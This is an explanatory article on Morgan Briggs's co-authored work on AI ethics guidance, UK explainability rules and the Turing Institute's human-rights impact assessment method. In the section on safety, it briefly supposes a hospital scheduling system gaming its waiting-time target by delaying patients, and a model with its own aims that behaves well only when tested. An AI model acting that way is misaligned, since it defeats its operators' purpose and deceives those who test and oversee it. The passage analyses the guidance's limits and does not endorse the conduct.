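# Morgan Briggs's work on AI ethics guidance and human-rights impact assessment

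## Morgan Briggs's career and the ideas her work starts from

Morgan Briggs is a data scientist who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). At the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, she helped write guidance for public bodies and a method for judging how an AI system may affect people's rights. She nearly always writes with others. Her most frequent co-author is David Leslie, whose staff page, Queen Mary University of London's *Professor David Leslie*, gives two posts: professor of ethics, technology and society at the university, and director of ethics and responsible innovation research at the Turing. The main works with Briggs among the authors are:

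- *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law*, by Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), a primer for the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human-rights organisation.
- *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), the 2021 proposal (HUDERAF), which the Turing team submitted to the Council of Europe in September 2021 and published the next year.
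- *Engaging children with AI ethics*, by Aitken and Briggs (2022), a paper for a seminar series on computing education.
- *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*, by Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2024), and *AI Fairness in Practice*, by Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2024), two of a series of eight workbooks for the public sector.
- *Reality Check*, by Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), a call for new ways to evaluate what AI does in the real world.

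### Career

Briggs majored in business data science and religious studies for her first degree, at Wake Forest University in the United States. Most of her undergraduate research was on food insecurity and food distribution. In Green Templeton College's *Morgan Briggs*, a 2019 student profile, she explained that this subject requires both large datasets and knowledge of policy, institutions and the people who go short of food. She therefore chose the MSc in Social Data Science at the Oxford Internet Institute, which combines social science with quantitative courses.

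At the Turing she became research associate for data science and ethics, in the ethics team of the Public Policy Programme. According to her 2023 speaker biography for the Scottish AI Summit, she also co-led the team's work on children's rights. She taught for the Oxford Character Project at the University of Oxford, where she co-led weekly sessions on virtue ethics (the branch of ethics concerned with good character) and on the hazards of organisations in the tech sector. In a talk recorded in April 2023, *Exploring Children's Rights and Child-Centred AI*, Briggs spoke with Wong and two other colleagues. Her biography for the talk lists research on explaining AI decisions, data justice, children's rights (with UNICEF), and how ideas of privacy, agency and trust in AI differ between cultures.

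The latest biography dates from 2023. Schwartz and colleagues still listed her affiliation as the Turing in May 2025, but the available sources do not show where she works now.

The Alan Turing Institute opened in 2015 as the national institute for data science and added AI later, according to its strategy (Alan Turing Institute, 2023). Its Public Policy Programme followed in May 2018, to help governments use data-intensive technology. Since 2025, under pressure from the government, the institute has turned towards defence and national security. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reports that it closed, spun out or completed 78 research projects because they did not fit the new focus. Both co-directors of the Public Policy Programme had left by September 2025. When a question in the House of Lords raised the programme's possible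 closure, the minister's answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), neither confirmed it nor ruled it out.

### What a shared byline can show

The Council of Europe primer has six authors, with Briggs listed last. She is third of eleven on the introductory workbook, third of thirteen on the fairness workbook, and ninth of twenty on *Reality Check*. Author order means different things in different fields, and none of these lists records who did what, so her position doesn't show which chapters or ideas were hers.

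A joint report shows that its authors were willing to publish it under their names. The primer's disclaimer says that its opinions are the authors' responsibility and need not match the Council of Europe's official policy. Briggs's co-authorship is decent evidence that she accepted the primer's general line in 2021, but poor evidence that she would have chosen any particular wording, would defend every proposal equally strongly, or still holds all of its views. Much of the primer's content, including its nine principles for AI law, comes from a study by a Council of Europe committee. Calling these "Briggs's principles" would leave out the committee and her five co-authors.

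Very little of the available material gives Briggs's views alone. Her college profile is in the first person, but it covers her reasons as a new student for choosing a course, not her position on AI policy. In her professional work, the closest source is a paper with Mhairi Aitken, a sociologist at the Turing. Aitken and Briggs argue that the growing interest in engaging children with AI should extend to its ethics. Because the paper has only two authors, an idea in it is more likely to be hers than one in the 2023 talk, which had four, though still not certainly hers.

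Her biographies and the abstract of that talk don't mention AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) or extreme risks such as human extinction, but this doesn't show what she thinks about either. The primer opens by describing society as at a turning point for the future of humanity, but the warning signs it lists are surveillance, manipulation and discrimination. Six people wrote it, so the views in it may not be hers alone.

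### The primer: what counts as AI, and which rights it touches

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, had 47 member states when the primer came out. It oversees the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty in force since 1953. In September 2019 its Committee of Ministers asked an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. In its *Feasibility Study* of December 2020, CAHAI concluded that existing rules were inadequate and that a new framework was needed. Leslie and colleagues wrote the primer to explain that study to general readers before a consultation, so it presents CAHAI's case and does not test it independently.

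The primer defines AI systems by their role in the human world, as algorithmic models that perform cognitive or perceptual functions once reserved for thinking, judging human beings. The definition covers any technique, even linear regression, one of the oldest methods in statistics. In the primer's running example, a team chooses it to predict crop yields for farming co-operatives because they can fully explain its results. This breadth makes sense in a text about rights, since a crude scoring formula can deprive someone of a job or a benefit as surely as a sophisticated one. But it also leaves the boundary vague, because a good deal of ordinary software does what clerks once did by judgement. The definition therefore gives a court little help in deciding what counts as AI.

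In the primer, machine learning means computing that finds patterns in data and uses them to predict an outcome for a new case. The computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) as it works through examples. In supervised learning, the examples come with the right answers, such as emails that people have labelled as spam. Unsupervised learning has no labels and groups similar items together. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, often in a simulation, and adjusts according to rewards and penalties. Leslie and colleagues warn that the word "learning" is slightly misleading because the machine does not learn as people do. Its output changes with its input data, and much of their argument about discrimination depends on this fact.

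The primer defines human rights as basic rights and freedoms that every person has from birth to death. Governments have a duty to respect, protect and fulfil these rights, and people are entitled to a legal remedy when a government fails to do so. The rights include civil and political ones, such as fair trial, privacy and free expression, and social, economic and cultural ones, such as safe working conditions and social security. According to the primer, AI puts pressure on both kinds.

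| Right | Example in the primer | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty and justice | Software that scores a convicted person's risk of reoffending, for use in sentencing | The defendant cannot examine or contest the score |
| Privacy | Software that reads a job candidate's face, voice and choice of words to predict a "successful" hire | Intrusion into the candidate's body and emotions |
| Expression, association and assembly | Live facial recognition | People lose their anonymity and hold back from public life |
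| Equality and non-discrimination | Predictive policing | Police disproportionately suspect and arrest members of marginalised groups |
| Social and economic rights | Apps that manage ride-hailing and delivery workers | Workers have little recourse against wrong pay or unfair decisions |

These systems predict, score, rank or recognise. The primer appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. It mentions fake videos and fake accounts, but the typical AI system it describes is one that sorts people.

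### One right, from technology to duty

Non-discrimination illustrates the whole argument. A predictive policing system uses past police records to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit it. If officers used to stop and arrest one group more readily than another, the records reflect that difference in policing, and the model uses it as if it were a difference in crime. Officers then act on the forecast, and their actions produce new records, which go back into the model. Leslie and colleagues call this a feedback loop.

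Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police send 20 patrols to the first and 10 to the second, and each patrol records two offences. The records show 40 offences in the first district and 20 in the second. A system that allocates next year's patrols in proportion to those records will again send 20 and 10, and the records will again show 40 and 20. The forecast will look accurate every year, and the imbalance will persist. If the police chief then moves five patrols from the second district to the first because more crime is recorded there, the counts will become 50 and 10, which will seem to justify the move.

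Article 14 of, and Protocol 12 to, the European Convention on Human Rights already prohibit discrimination on protected grounds. The primer interprets this as covering intersectional discrimination, for example against young men of one ethnic group, where neither age nor ethnicity alone explains the treatment. It applies the right to non-discrimination to every stage of a system's life, including the human decision to use it. It also raises the harder problem of models that may unjustly sort people by traits no law has traditionally protected.

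States must make sure that the AI systems they deploy do not lead to unlawful discrimination, and they should apply the strictest scrutiny in sensitive fields such as policing, asylum, health and social security. When they buy a system, they should include equality requirements in the contract process, and an independent auditor should check the system for discriminatory effects before it goes live. States should also place proportionate requirements on private companies and encourage diversity in the AI workforce.

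The audit is the most concrete of these duties, but on its own it would probably miss the loop. In the invented case, an auditor who compared the forecast with police records before launch would find a good match, because both carry the same bias. The widening gap appears only after officers act on the forecasts. The primer partly addresses this elsewhere by calling for assessment throughout a project and continuous monitoring after deployment. That works only if the people monitoring have a measure of crime that doesn't come from police records.

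### Binding law, soft law and the gaps

Most of those duties were proposals in 2021, and whether a state must follow a proposal depends on the form it takes. States that formally adopt a binding instrument, such as a treaty, must follow it. Non-binding instruments, or soft law, guide behaviour without legal penalties. They include codes of conduct, ethical guidelines and certification labels. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not legally binding, but the European Convention, which came into force in 1953, is.

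Soft law dominated AI governance at the time. According to the CAHAI survey that Leslie and colleagues cite, 30 member states had strategies or policies on AI, but only four had adopted specific legal frameworks, all of them for self-driving cars. Two were drafting laws on recruitment and on automated decisions by public authorities. The primer acknowledges that organisations can write soft law quickly, revise it easily and sometimes change their own culture with it. But many of the organisations that proposed ethical principles also argued for regulating themselves, and critics found internal review panels opaque or ineffective. The primer therefore recommends voluntary codes alongside mandatory rules, not in place of them.

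Binding law can also be tighter or looser. A convention sets out specific rights and obligations. A framework convention has the same standing in international law, but it states broad principles and usually gives governments general duties rather than giving individuals concrete rights. Someone whom the police stopped because of a biased forecast might have a defined right to rely on under a convention, but under a framework convention much would depend on how the government chose to carry out its duty. According to the primer, however, a convention could prove too rigid and block useful applications. The Council of Europe chose a framework convention for its AI treaty, which it adopted in May 2024.

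Existing law had gaps when the primer appeared. No international law dealt specifically with AI, and lawmakers had written many of the relevant instruments before AI was common. More importantly, Leslie and colleagues note that some safeguards had no firm legal guarantee, including human oversight of AI systems and the ability to explain their results. Individual rights also don't cover some harms well. If targeted disinformation distorts an election, it damages the institution, but no single voter may be able to prove a personal injury. They add that legal uncertainty could hold back beneficial innovation, which is plausible, but they give no evidence for it.

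### Due diligence

Because a treaty between states does not set out a project team's day-to-day work, the primer also uses human rights due diligence. This is the continuing duty to find, prevent, reduce and account for harm that one's activities may do to people's rights. For companies, the responsibility to respect human rights comes from the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are themselves soft law.

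A police force that wanted to buy the forecasting system described above would first have to ask whom the system might harm, and change or drop the plan if the answer was bad. The force would then have to monitor whom officers were stopping, and answer to the people affected for the results. A single check before purchase would not meet the duty, because the system, the data and the way officers use them all change.

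The primer presents impact assessment as one practical means of doing this, alongside certification, independent audits, automated monitoring and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under controlled conditions. It notes that self-certification tools have limits, and that automated monitoring can weaken human oversight and erode the skills of the people who check compliance. It discusses impact assessment only briefly. It suggests effects an assessment might cover, such as well-being, public health and inequality, but gives no procedure for weighing one harm against another or deciding when a project should stop. The Turing team put forward a procedure in the 2021 proposal.

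## Guidance for public-sector teams on explaining and governing AI

The primer is mainly about governments' duties to people. The Turing team also wrote for the staff who build, buy and run AI systems. Its best-known guidance is about the ability to explain a system's results, which is described in the primer as a legally weak safeguard.

The Turing wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and the two bodies published it in May 2020. According to the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*, an independent review of the AI industry recommended the work in October 2017, and the government commissioned it in April 2018. The guidance is not a statutory code, but data protection law requires some of what it recommends.

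Briggs was probably still a master's student at the time. The Turing's programme website names Leslie as a co-author of the 2020 guidance and mentions Briggs only as a past contributor to a later series of workbooks (The Alan Turing Institute). Her documented contribution to the work on explanation is a workbook with the same title as the guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021). It condenses the guidance and adds a case about recruitment software, drawing on two workshops that Leslie and Briggs co-hosted in January 2021.

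### What counts as an explanation

The guidance has four principles. Organisations should be transparent, which includes telling people in advance that AI will play a part in a decision about them. They should be accountable, with a named role in charge and a human contact for complaints. They should consider context, because a film recommendation and a benefits decision call for different explanations. And they should reflect on impacts throughout the project.

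In this scheme, an explanation justifies a result to the person it affects. The process part covers how staff chose the data, tested the model and checked for bias, and the outcome part gives the reasons for the particular decision. A bank could describe its testing in detail without telling a customer why it refused a loan.

Leslie and Briggs set out six tasks for a project team:

1. Choose which explanations to prioritise, given the sector and what is at stake for the person.
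2. Collect and prepare data in a way that will support those explanations.
3. Build or select a model from which staff can extract the information they need.
4. Translate the model's statistical result into reasons that people can understand, and check that the correlations behind it make sense.
5. Train the staff who will use the results, including in when to distrust them.
6. Put the explanation together and deliver it at the right time, as a conversation with a competent person.

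The order matters because a team that trains an opaque model first and thinks about explanation afterwards may have no good reasons to give. The guidance allows "black box" models, whose internal logic people cannot follow, but only if the extra tools used to interpret them accurately show how the models behave.

### The rejected applicant

In the recruitment case, an employer receives hundreds of applications for each vacancy and is considering using software to decide whom to interview. It could train a model on more than 6,000 past applications. Possible inputs include experience, skills, degree subject, gender, ethnicity and whether an employee referred the applicant. Leslie and Briggs leave the choice of model open. They note that linear regression is easier to interpret than a neural network, but also becomes hard to follow with 20 or 30 inputs. They add that an explainable model can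 still be unfair.

The workbook gives workshop groups checklists, not a model answer, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the trained model amounts to a points score: four points for each year of experience, three for each required skill and ten for a referral, with an interview at 40 points. An applicant with five years' experience, four skills and no referral scores 20 + 12 = 32, and the system sends a rejection. Using the workbook's six types of explanation and its list of staff roles, the employer could answer the applicant like this:

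| Type of explanation | What the applicant should learn | Who supplies it | From which records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The score, the threshold and how much each input counted | Data scientist; the hiring manager puts it in plain words | The applicant's stored inputs and the model's weights |
| Responsibility | Who runs the tool, how to get a human review and how long it takes | Product manager and senior management | List of roles and the review procedure |
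| Data | Which parts of the CV and form the tool used, and what it was trained on | The specialist who collects and prepares the data | Data sources and quality checks |
| Fairness | Whether the same application with a different gender or ethnicity would have had the same result | Data scientist and compliance officer | Results of bias tests |
| Safety and performance | How often the tool is wrong | Data scientist | Test and monitoring results |
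| Impact | What the rejection means, and what might change the result next time | Product manager and hiring manager | Impact assessment |

Leslie and Briggs advise most organisations to explain rationale and responsibility first and offer the rest in further layers. A short email could therefore give the score, the main reasons and a contact for review, with a link to everything else.

In this example, a referral would have raised the score to 42, so an honest email would have to tell the applicant that they missed an interview because they knew nobody at the company. Few employers would want to send that, and their reluctance is useful for the fourth task, which requires staff to ask whether the model's correlations are legitimate reasons. A referral may show little more than who already works there, so the employer could drop it from the score before anyone receives a rejection.

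The workbook contains one slip that could hurt applicants. It gives "maximising precision" as a way to reduce false negatives, which in this case are suitable people whom the tool rejects. Precision is the share of invited applicants who are suitable, so raising it reduces false positives. If 100 applicants are suitable and the tool invites only 20 of them and nobody else, its precision is 100% even though it rejects the other 80. The measure that matters to those 80 is recall, the share of suitable applicants whom the tool invites, which is only 20%.

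### Automated decisions and the law since 2025

The employer's plan also leaves the decision to the system, and the hiring manager may then personalise the email. UK law has special safeguards for decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect and are made without meaningful human involvement. The ICO published draft guidance on these safeguards, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. As Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains, under the draft, someone should actively review the decision before it takes effect, so rewording a rejection email would hardly count.

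Real employers make the same mistake. The ICO spoke with 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Arnold & Porter adds that several did not know or did not acknowledge that they were doing so.

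The draft also requires organisations to give people information about the actual outcome and the aspects of their own case that influenced it. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* points out that an organisation cannot just repeat its privacy notice. The requirement is close to the outcome-based explanation in the 2020 guidance. For solely automated decisions, the regulator now treats as a legal requirement much of what it and the Turing once recommended as good practice.

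The future of the 2020 guidance is less clear. After the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, the ICO placed a notice on *Explaining decisions made with AI* that it was under review. The ICO's 2026 list of guidance in development included the update on automated decisions but not the explanation guidance. Since May 2026 the ICO has had a legal duty to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter expects the code to take effect in 2027, when courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. The ICO intends the code to cover explainability, bias and redress, according to *Our plan of action*, so it may replace the 2020 guidance. For now the ICO still uses that guidance. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it is one of four pieces of guidance behind the regulator's work on AI agents.

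### From values to a work plan

In 2019 the Turing, the UK's Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service published official guidance on AI ethics and safety for the public sector. Leslie set out its method in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019). The National AI Strategy of 2021 made updating this guidance a "key action". The Turing team, including Briggs, updated it between 2021 and 2023, producing the eight-part series *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*.

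The series starts from four values, which are to respect the dignity of individuals, connect with others openly, care for everyone's wellbeing, and protect justice and the public interest. The team calls them the SUM values because they are meant to support, underwrite and motivate responsible projects. In the introductory workbook, Leslie and colleagues acknowledge that these values do not specify how to design a system. Six principles are more concrete and provide some of that guidance. Each has its own governance actions, which are the checks staff must carry out and the records they must produce.

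| Principle | What the team must achieve | Main governance action | Sector used for examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Stay alert to the project's real-world effects | Stakeholder engagement and impact assessment | Urban planning |
| Safety | Make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust | Safety self-assessment and risk management | Transport |
| Accountability | Make people answerable and the project auditable | Process log | Education |
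| Fairness | Reduce bias and avoid discriminatory harm | Bias self-assessment and a statement of the chosen fairness criteria | Healthcare |
| Explainability | Be able to explain and justify both process and results | Explainability assurance | Social care |
| Data stewardship | Protect data quality, integrity and privacy | Data factsheet | Policing and criminal justice |

There are eight workbooks, including an introduction and two on sustainability. The Alan Turing Institute had published the first four by December 2023, when UKAuthority's *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI* also reported plans for a digital platform. All eight are now on that platform as web pages, with downloadable workbooks and online boards for workshop exercises. The institute's *Accessibility Statement* describes the site as a more accessible version of the PDF workbooks, so it is largely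 a library of training material, not software that runs the checks for a team.

Process-based governance turns the principles into a work plan. For each stage of its project, from planning and data collection to training, testing, use and retirement, a team decides which governance actions it needs, in proportion to the risk. It assigns each action to a role and sets a date for repeating it. Staff record what they did in the process log, which an auditor or a new colleague can read later.

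### Fairness in a health service

*AI Fairness in Practice* sets a minimum standard that Leslie and colleagues call discriminatory non-harm. An AI system and the people behind it should not discriminate directly, by treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or disability, or indirectly, through a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage. They also should not subject anyone to discriminatory harassment. The standard covers medical data as well as social data because a diagnostic model may perform badly for a group that is underrepresented in its training data.

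One example in the workbook is a diagnosis app that a national health system offers to every registered patient. After the launch, the team discovers that the app favours younger, richer and more digitally confident people. The workbook distinguishes six kinds of fairness, and a team could use them to plan its log:

- **Application fairness** concerns the decision to use an app at all. At the planning stage, the service manager records who lacks a smartphone and how those patients will get equivalent help.
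- **Data fairness** requires suitable and representative data. The data lead notes which groups are missing from the medical records.
- **Model design and development fairness** concerns what the model predicts and from which inputs. A clinician and a data scientist check both.
- **Metric-based fairness** requires a formal measure of equal treatment, which the team must choose and justify in plain language.
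- **System implementation fairness** concerns the people who use the results. Clinicians learn the app's limits and when to overrule it.
- **Ecosystem fairness** concerns the institutions and policies around the project, such as unequal access to healthcare. The team can record these problems but probably cannot solve them.

Suppose 1,000 users have a disease, 900 from a group well covered by the training data and 100 from a group covered badly. The app detects 810 cases in the larger group (90%) and 60 in the smaller one (60%). Its overall detection rate is 87%, which hides the difference. If the team has chosen equal detection rates as its fairness measure, it will find the problem in testing, before launch. But that measure doesn't count patients who never managed to install the app. The workbook's example is about those patients, and only the planning check would catch their exclusion.

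Some of this is already a legal duty. In its section of the workbook, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, explains that public bodies must consider, before using an AI system, how it may affect people with protected characteristics, and must monitor its actual effects afterwards. If they expect unlawful discrimination, they should not use the system.

### What the series means by safety

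In the technical sense used in these workbooks, a safe system gives correct results often enough, reliably does what its designers intended, protects itself and its data from intruders, and keeps working under difficult conditions.

AI alignment overlaps only partly with this guidance. A hospital might train a scheduling system to minimise recorded waiting time, and the system might learn to delay putting patients on the list. It could be accurate, secure and robust by its own measure and still work against the hospital's purpose. The workbooks would treat this mainly as a human error in choosing the target, and a good impact assessment might catch it. They offer much less help with a model that has acquired its own aims in training, especially if it behaves well whenever someone tests it. The recruitment workbook comes closest to addressing this when Leslie and Briggs recommend stress tests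 for "skewed goal-execution" in reinforcement learning, but they mention it only once and do not develop it.

### A model the buyer cannot inspect

Most of the method works only if a team can inspect the data and the model, or at least obtain records from someone who can. A local council that rents a general-purpose language model from a large company often can't. It doesn't know exactly what the training data contained, it can't trace how billions of parameters produced an answer, and the supplier may change the model after the council has tested it.

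In one such case in the fairness workbook, a team customises a large language model to answer questions about a public service. After launch, it discovers that the chatbot gives racist and sexist replies when customers enter certain names. Leslie and colleagues expect buyers to make sure suppliers can show how they reduced bias. This is a sensible contract condition, but a small council has little bargaining power, and the supplier's evidence may concern other uses. The council also remains responsible under data protection law for the decisions it makes with a bought tool, as Arnold & Porter notes. In a report on advertising technology, the ICO (2026) similarly warned organisations not to rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. According to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*, the regulator plans separate data protection guidance for bodies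 that buy AI tools.

The council can still test what the chatbot does. It could send 500 typical questions, each under names associated with different groups, and compare the replies. This would probably have revealed the fault in the workbook's chatbot before launch. But even with no failures in 500 independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level, or up to 600 offensive replies a year if the service answers 100,000 questions. That estimate holds only while the questions and the model stay the same, so the council would have to repeat the test after each update and monitor live conversations.

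A rationale explanation is harder to give. The council can ask the model why it gave an answer, but the reply is more generated text and may not describe what happened inside the model. The guidance addresses this problem reasonably by tying the required degree of interpretability to the effect on the person. The council could use the chatbot to point residents to the right form, but it should not let the chatbot decide who receives housing support, because the council could not give a refused applicant reliable reasons.

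### Does the guidance change what public bodies do?

AI ethics principles are often criticised as too vague to constrain anyone. Leslie and colleagues respond with process-based governance, which assigns a name, a date and a record to each principle. This addresses the vagueness fairly well, but the team that wants to launch a system still assesses its own work and decides how many checks are proportionate. It could fill in every entry in the log and still deploy a harmful system. Leslie and colleagues do require monitoring after launch, and an auditor can use the log to find out who approved what. Neither helps much if nobody outside the team reads the log or has the power to stop the project.

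Evidence of use is limited. Leslie, who wrote the 2019 guidance, said in 2023 that it was widely used, UKAuthority reported, but the claim comes without figures. The Equality and Human Rights Commission and the ICO helped test workshop activities, and the Turing's website describes pilots with public-sector organisations. In February 2025 the institute offered public-sector staff a one-hour online session on the programme, according to *Alan Turing Institute workshop on AI Ethics and Governance in Practice programme*. These activities show that the team tested and promoted its material, but not that the workbooks led a public body to reject a bad system, correct a biased one or give anyone a better explanation. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the number of errors, complaints and successful appeals in projects that used the method with the number in similar projects that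 did not.

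## Assessing an AI system's effect on human rights

The procedure that the primer lacked is in the Turing team's 2021 proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework*, by Leslie, Christopher Burr, Mhairi Aitken, Michael Katell, Briggs and Cami Rincon. CAHAI's policy group had already outlined an assessment and asked the institute to make it workable. The result runs to more than 300 pages, many of them questionnaires and templates, and has four parts:

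1. In the Preliminary Context-Based Risk Analysis (PCRA), a project team answers a questionnaire and gets a first estimate of the risks.
2. In the stakeholder engagement process, the team identifies the people its system may affect and decides how to involve them.
3. In the impact assessment, which the 2021 proposal calls HUDERIA, the team and those people judge each possible harm and plan a response.
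4. In the assurance case, the team sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system meets goals such as safety or fairness.

The first part largely determines how much work goes into the others, so that low-risk projects require less work than dangerous ones. A hypothetical clinic illustrates the steps. It has 5,000 patients and wants software that sorts their phone calls by urgency.

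### Risk factors

The project team first uses the questionnaire to identify risk factors. The term comes from public health, where a risk factor is a condition associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not it causes the harm. Some factors are circumstantial, meaning they come from the setting and the team has little control over them. Others are modifiable because they come from the team's own choices.

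A prohibitive risk factor points to harm so severe, widespread or hard to undo that it outweighs anything the team could do to reduce the risk, so the team should stop. The lack of a legal basis for the clinic to use the software would be a prohibitive factor. A major risk factor points to a significant risk that the team can reduce to a tolerable level, and any important use in healthcare counts as one. A moderate risk factor points to a risk that the team can make broadly acceptable. It would apply to the clinic if nobody had yet tested the software's technique for a similar purpose in healthcare.

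For each factor, an automatic report lists what to examine in the impact assessment and what to prove in the assurance case. If staff answer "unsure", they should find out before going further.

The prohibitive category is weaker than its name suggests. When a team admits that its project has no legal basis, the form displays "STOP" but then lets the user continue with the questionnaire. This may be reasonable, since the remaining answers might help the team redesign the project. But the warning goes only to the team, not to a regulator or any other outsider.

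### The risk index number

The second half of the questionnaire covers 20 possible harms, from humiliation to interference with elections. For each one, the team estimates how likely the harm is and how grave it would be in the worst case. The proposal combines these estimates with the number of people affected to produce the risk index number (RIN):

RIN = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

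| Score | Gravity | People affected | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | – | 1–10,000 | – |
| 1 | Moderate or minor | 10,001–100,000 | Unlikely |
| 1.5 | – | 100,001–1,000,000 | – |
| 2 | Serious: temporary damage to dignity, autonomy or integrity | Over 1,000,000 | Possible |
| 3 | Critical: significant and lasting damage of the same kinds | – | Likely |
| 4 | Catastrophic: for example death, irreversible injury or loss of liberty | – | Very likely |

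A RIN of up to 5 is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. In the proposal's example, a system could deprive people of life or of their physical, psychological or moral integrity. The gravity of the harm is rated catastrophic (4), the system affects between 10,001 and 100,000 people (1), and the likelihood of the harm is rated possible (2). The RIN is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, which is high.

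Risk analysts more often multiply severity by likelihood. The Turing team adds them, arguing that the categories are approximately logarithmic, meaning that each step up a scale multiplies the underlying quantity. Adding steps on such scales is equivalent to multiplying the quantities, just as 100 × 1,000 has 2 + 3 = 5 zeros. The logarithmic assumption fits the number of people well, since each band is ten times as large as the one before, but it fits likelihood badly. "Likely" in the proposal means the harm will probably happen, so "very likely" can be at most about twice as probable.

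The team also wanted severity to count for more than likelihood, in line with United Nations guidance on human rights, and adding does help with that. The clinic's software might, in an unlikely case, leave a dying patient waiting. It will very likely annoy callers by making them repeat their details. If the clinic multiplied severity (gravity plus people) by likelihood, the deaths would score 4.5 × 1 = 4.5 and the annoyance 1.5 × 4 = 6. The annoyance would come first. With addition the two harms tie:

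| Harm | Gravity | People | Likelihood | RIN | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely deaths, 5,000 patients | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 | Moderate |
| Very likely annoyance, 5,000 patients | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 | Moderate |
| Likely serious harm, up to 10,000 people | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | Moderate |
| Likely wrongful detention, city of 300,000 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 8.5 | Very high |

Rating a death and an irritation equally is still a poor result. The report does treat them a little differently, because it tells the team to have experts and stakeholders confirm that the deaths are unlikely.

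*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* contains an error, shown in the third row. It gives a likely "serious" harm to between 1 and 10,000 people as an example of high risk, but this harm scores 5.5 in the proposal's own table, which is moderate. The authors may have meant a "critical" harm, which would score 6.5. The error matters because they use this case as evidence that they set the borderline scores cautiously.

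The fourth row uses the predictive policing system from the primer. Its score is very high because loss of liberty counts as catastrophic. No score stops a project by itself, but with one this high the police would have to consult experts and stakeholders on whether the risk is acceptable at all.

The formula is also limited because it takes the number of people affected from one answer about the whole system and uses it for every harm. That number can raise a project's overall risk level, but it can't change which harm ranks first.

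The Turing team knew that such scoring tables are crude and cited several of their critics. It replied that the score is provisional and that people whose rights are at stake will help correct it later. This is a fair defence of the tie, since the later assessment would rank the deaths first. It is less convincing when a score is too low, because the highest RIN also guides how deeply the team involves those people. The proposal recommends comprehensive engagement at 6.5, such as making patients partners in the project, but only "appropriate" engagement at 5.5. A clinic that underestimates the danger may therefore hear less from the patients who could have pointed it out.

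### Stakeholder engagement

The engagement process has five steps. First, the team works out which groups the system may affect, which of them are most vulnerable and which have the least influence. Second, team members consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice, which the proposal calls positionality reflection. Third, they choose an objective:

- to inform people of decisions;
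- to consult them on questions the team has already chosen;
- to partner with them, so that both sides help to set the agenda;
- to empower them to make decisions.

Fourth, the team picks a method that can achieve the objective. It can inform patients with a newsletter, consult them through phone interviews, or make them partners through a focus group. A citizens' jury, in which 12 to 24 people deliberate for two to seven days, can give them real power over the result. If the clinic has promised partnership, a newsletter isn't enough. The team also has to consider who can take part, since an online survey would miss patients without internet access, who may depend most on the phone line.

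In the fifth step, the team discusses its first four answers with the stakeholders and revises them. Patients might point out a group that the staff forgot, such as carers who call on someone else's behalf. The team then reports back throughout the project. Even if it has found no potential harm, it should consult some rights-holders and relevant organisations.

The Turing team warns that engagement can become merely a way to make a project look legitimate. To guard against this, it has the project team write down a clear goal and explain any compromise forced by time or money, which makes a weak process easier to spot.

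### The 2021 impact assessment

The third part presents the 20 harms again, this time as open questions. Having estimated how likely the software is to restrict patients' choices, the team now discusses with patients how, if at all, that could happen and what other harms the list has missed.

The team then judges severity by scale, scope and remediability. Scale is how grave the harm would be, and this judgment replaces the earlier worst-case guess. Scope is how many people the harm would reach and for how long. The team earlier used a single number for every harm, which it can now correct. In the proposal's example, an insurance model underestimates chronic illness in one racial group. The model may score everybody, but this harm falls on that group. Remediability is how far the victims could return to their earlier situation, which ranges from easy for lost time to impossible for death.

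At this point likelihood matters less, or not at all. The Turing team follows the UN Guiding Principles and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, whose guidance ranks problems mainly by their consequences for people. Likelihood was already a factor in the first stage, when deciding how much scrutiny the project needed. So the clinic would deal with the possible deaths before the annoyance, although the annoyance is far more likely.

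Addressing the most severe harms first prevents a team from dismissing a terrible harm because it seems improbable. It could also lead the team to spend its limited time on a remote danger before dealing with a probable and fairly serious one. The proposal reduces that problem by requiring a response to every harm, so severity decides only the order of the responses.

The team should first try to avoid the harm, then to reduce it, then to restore the victims to the position they were in before it, and only then to compensate them. For example, the clinic could avoid some deaths by sending every call about chest pain straight to a nurse. The team and the stakeholders record the measures in a mitigation plan, along with the names of the people responsible, a schedule for repeating the assessment and a way for patients to complain.

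### The assurance case

With an assurance case, a team tries to convince other people that it has carried out its mitigation plan. Engineers in aviation and energy have long used such cases to argue that a system is safe to operate.

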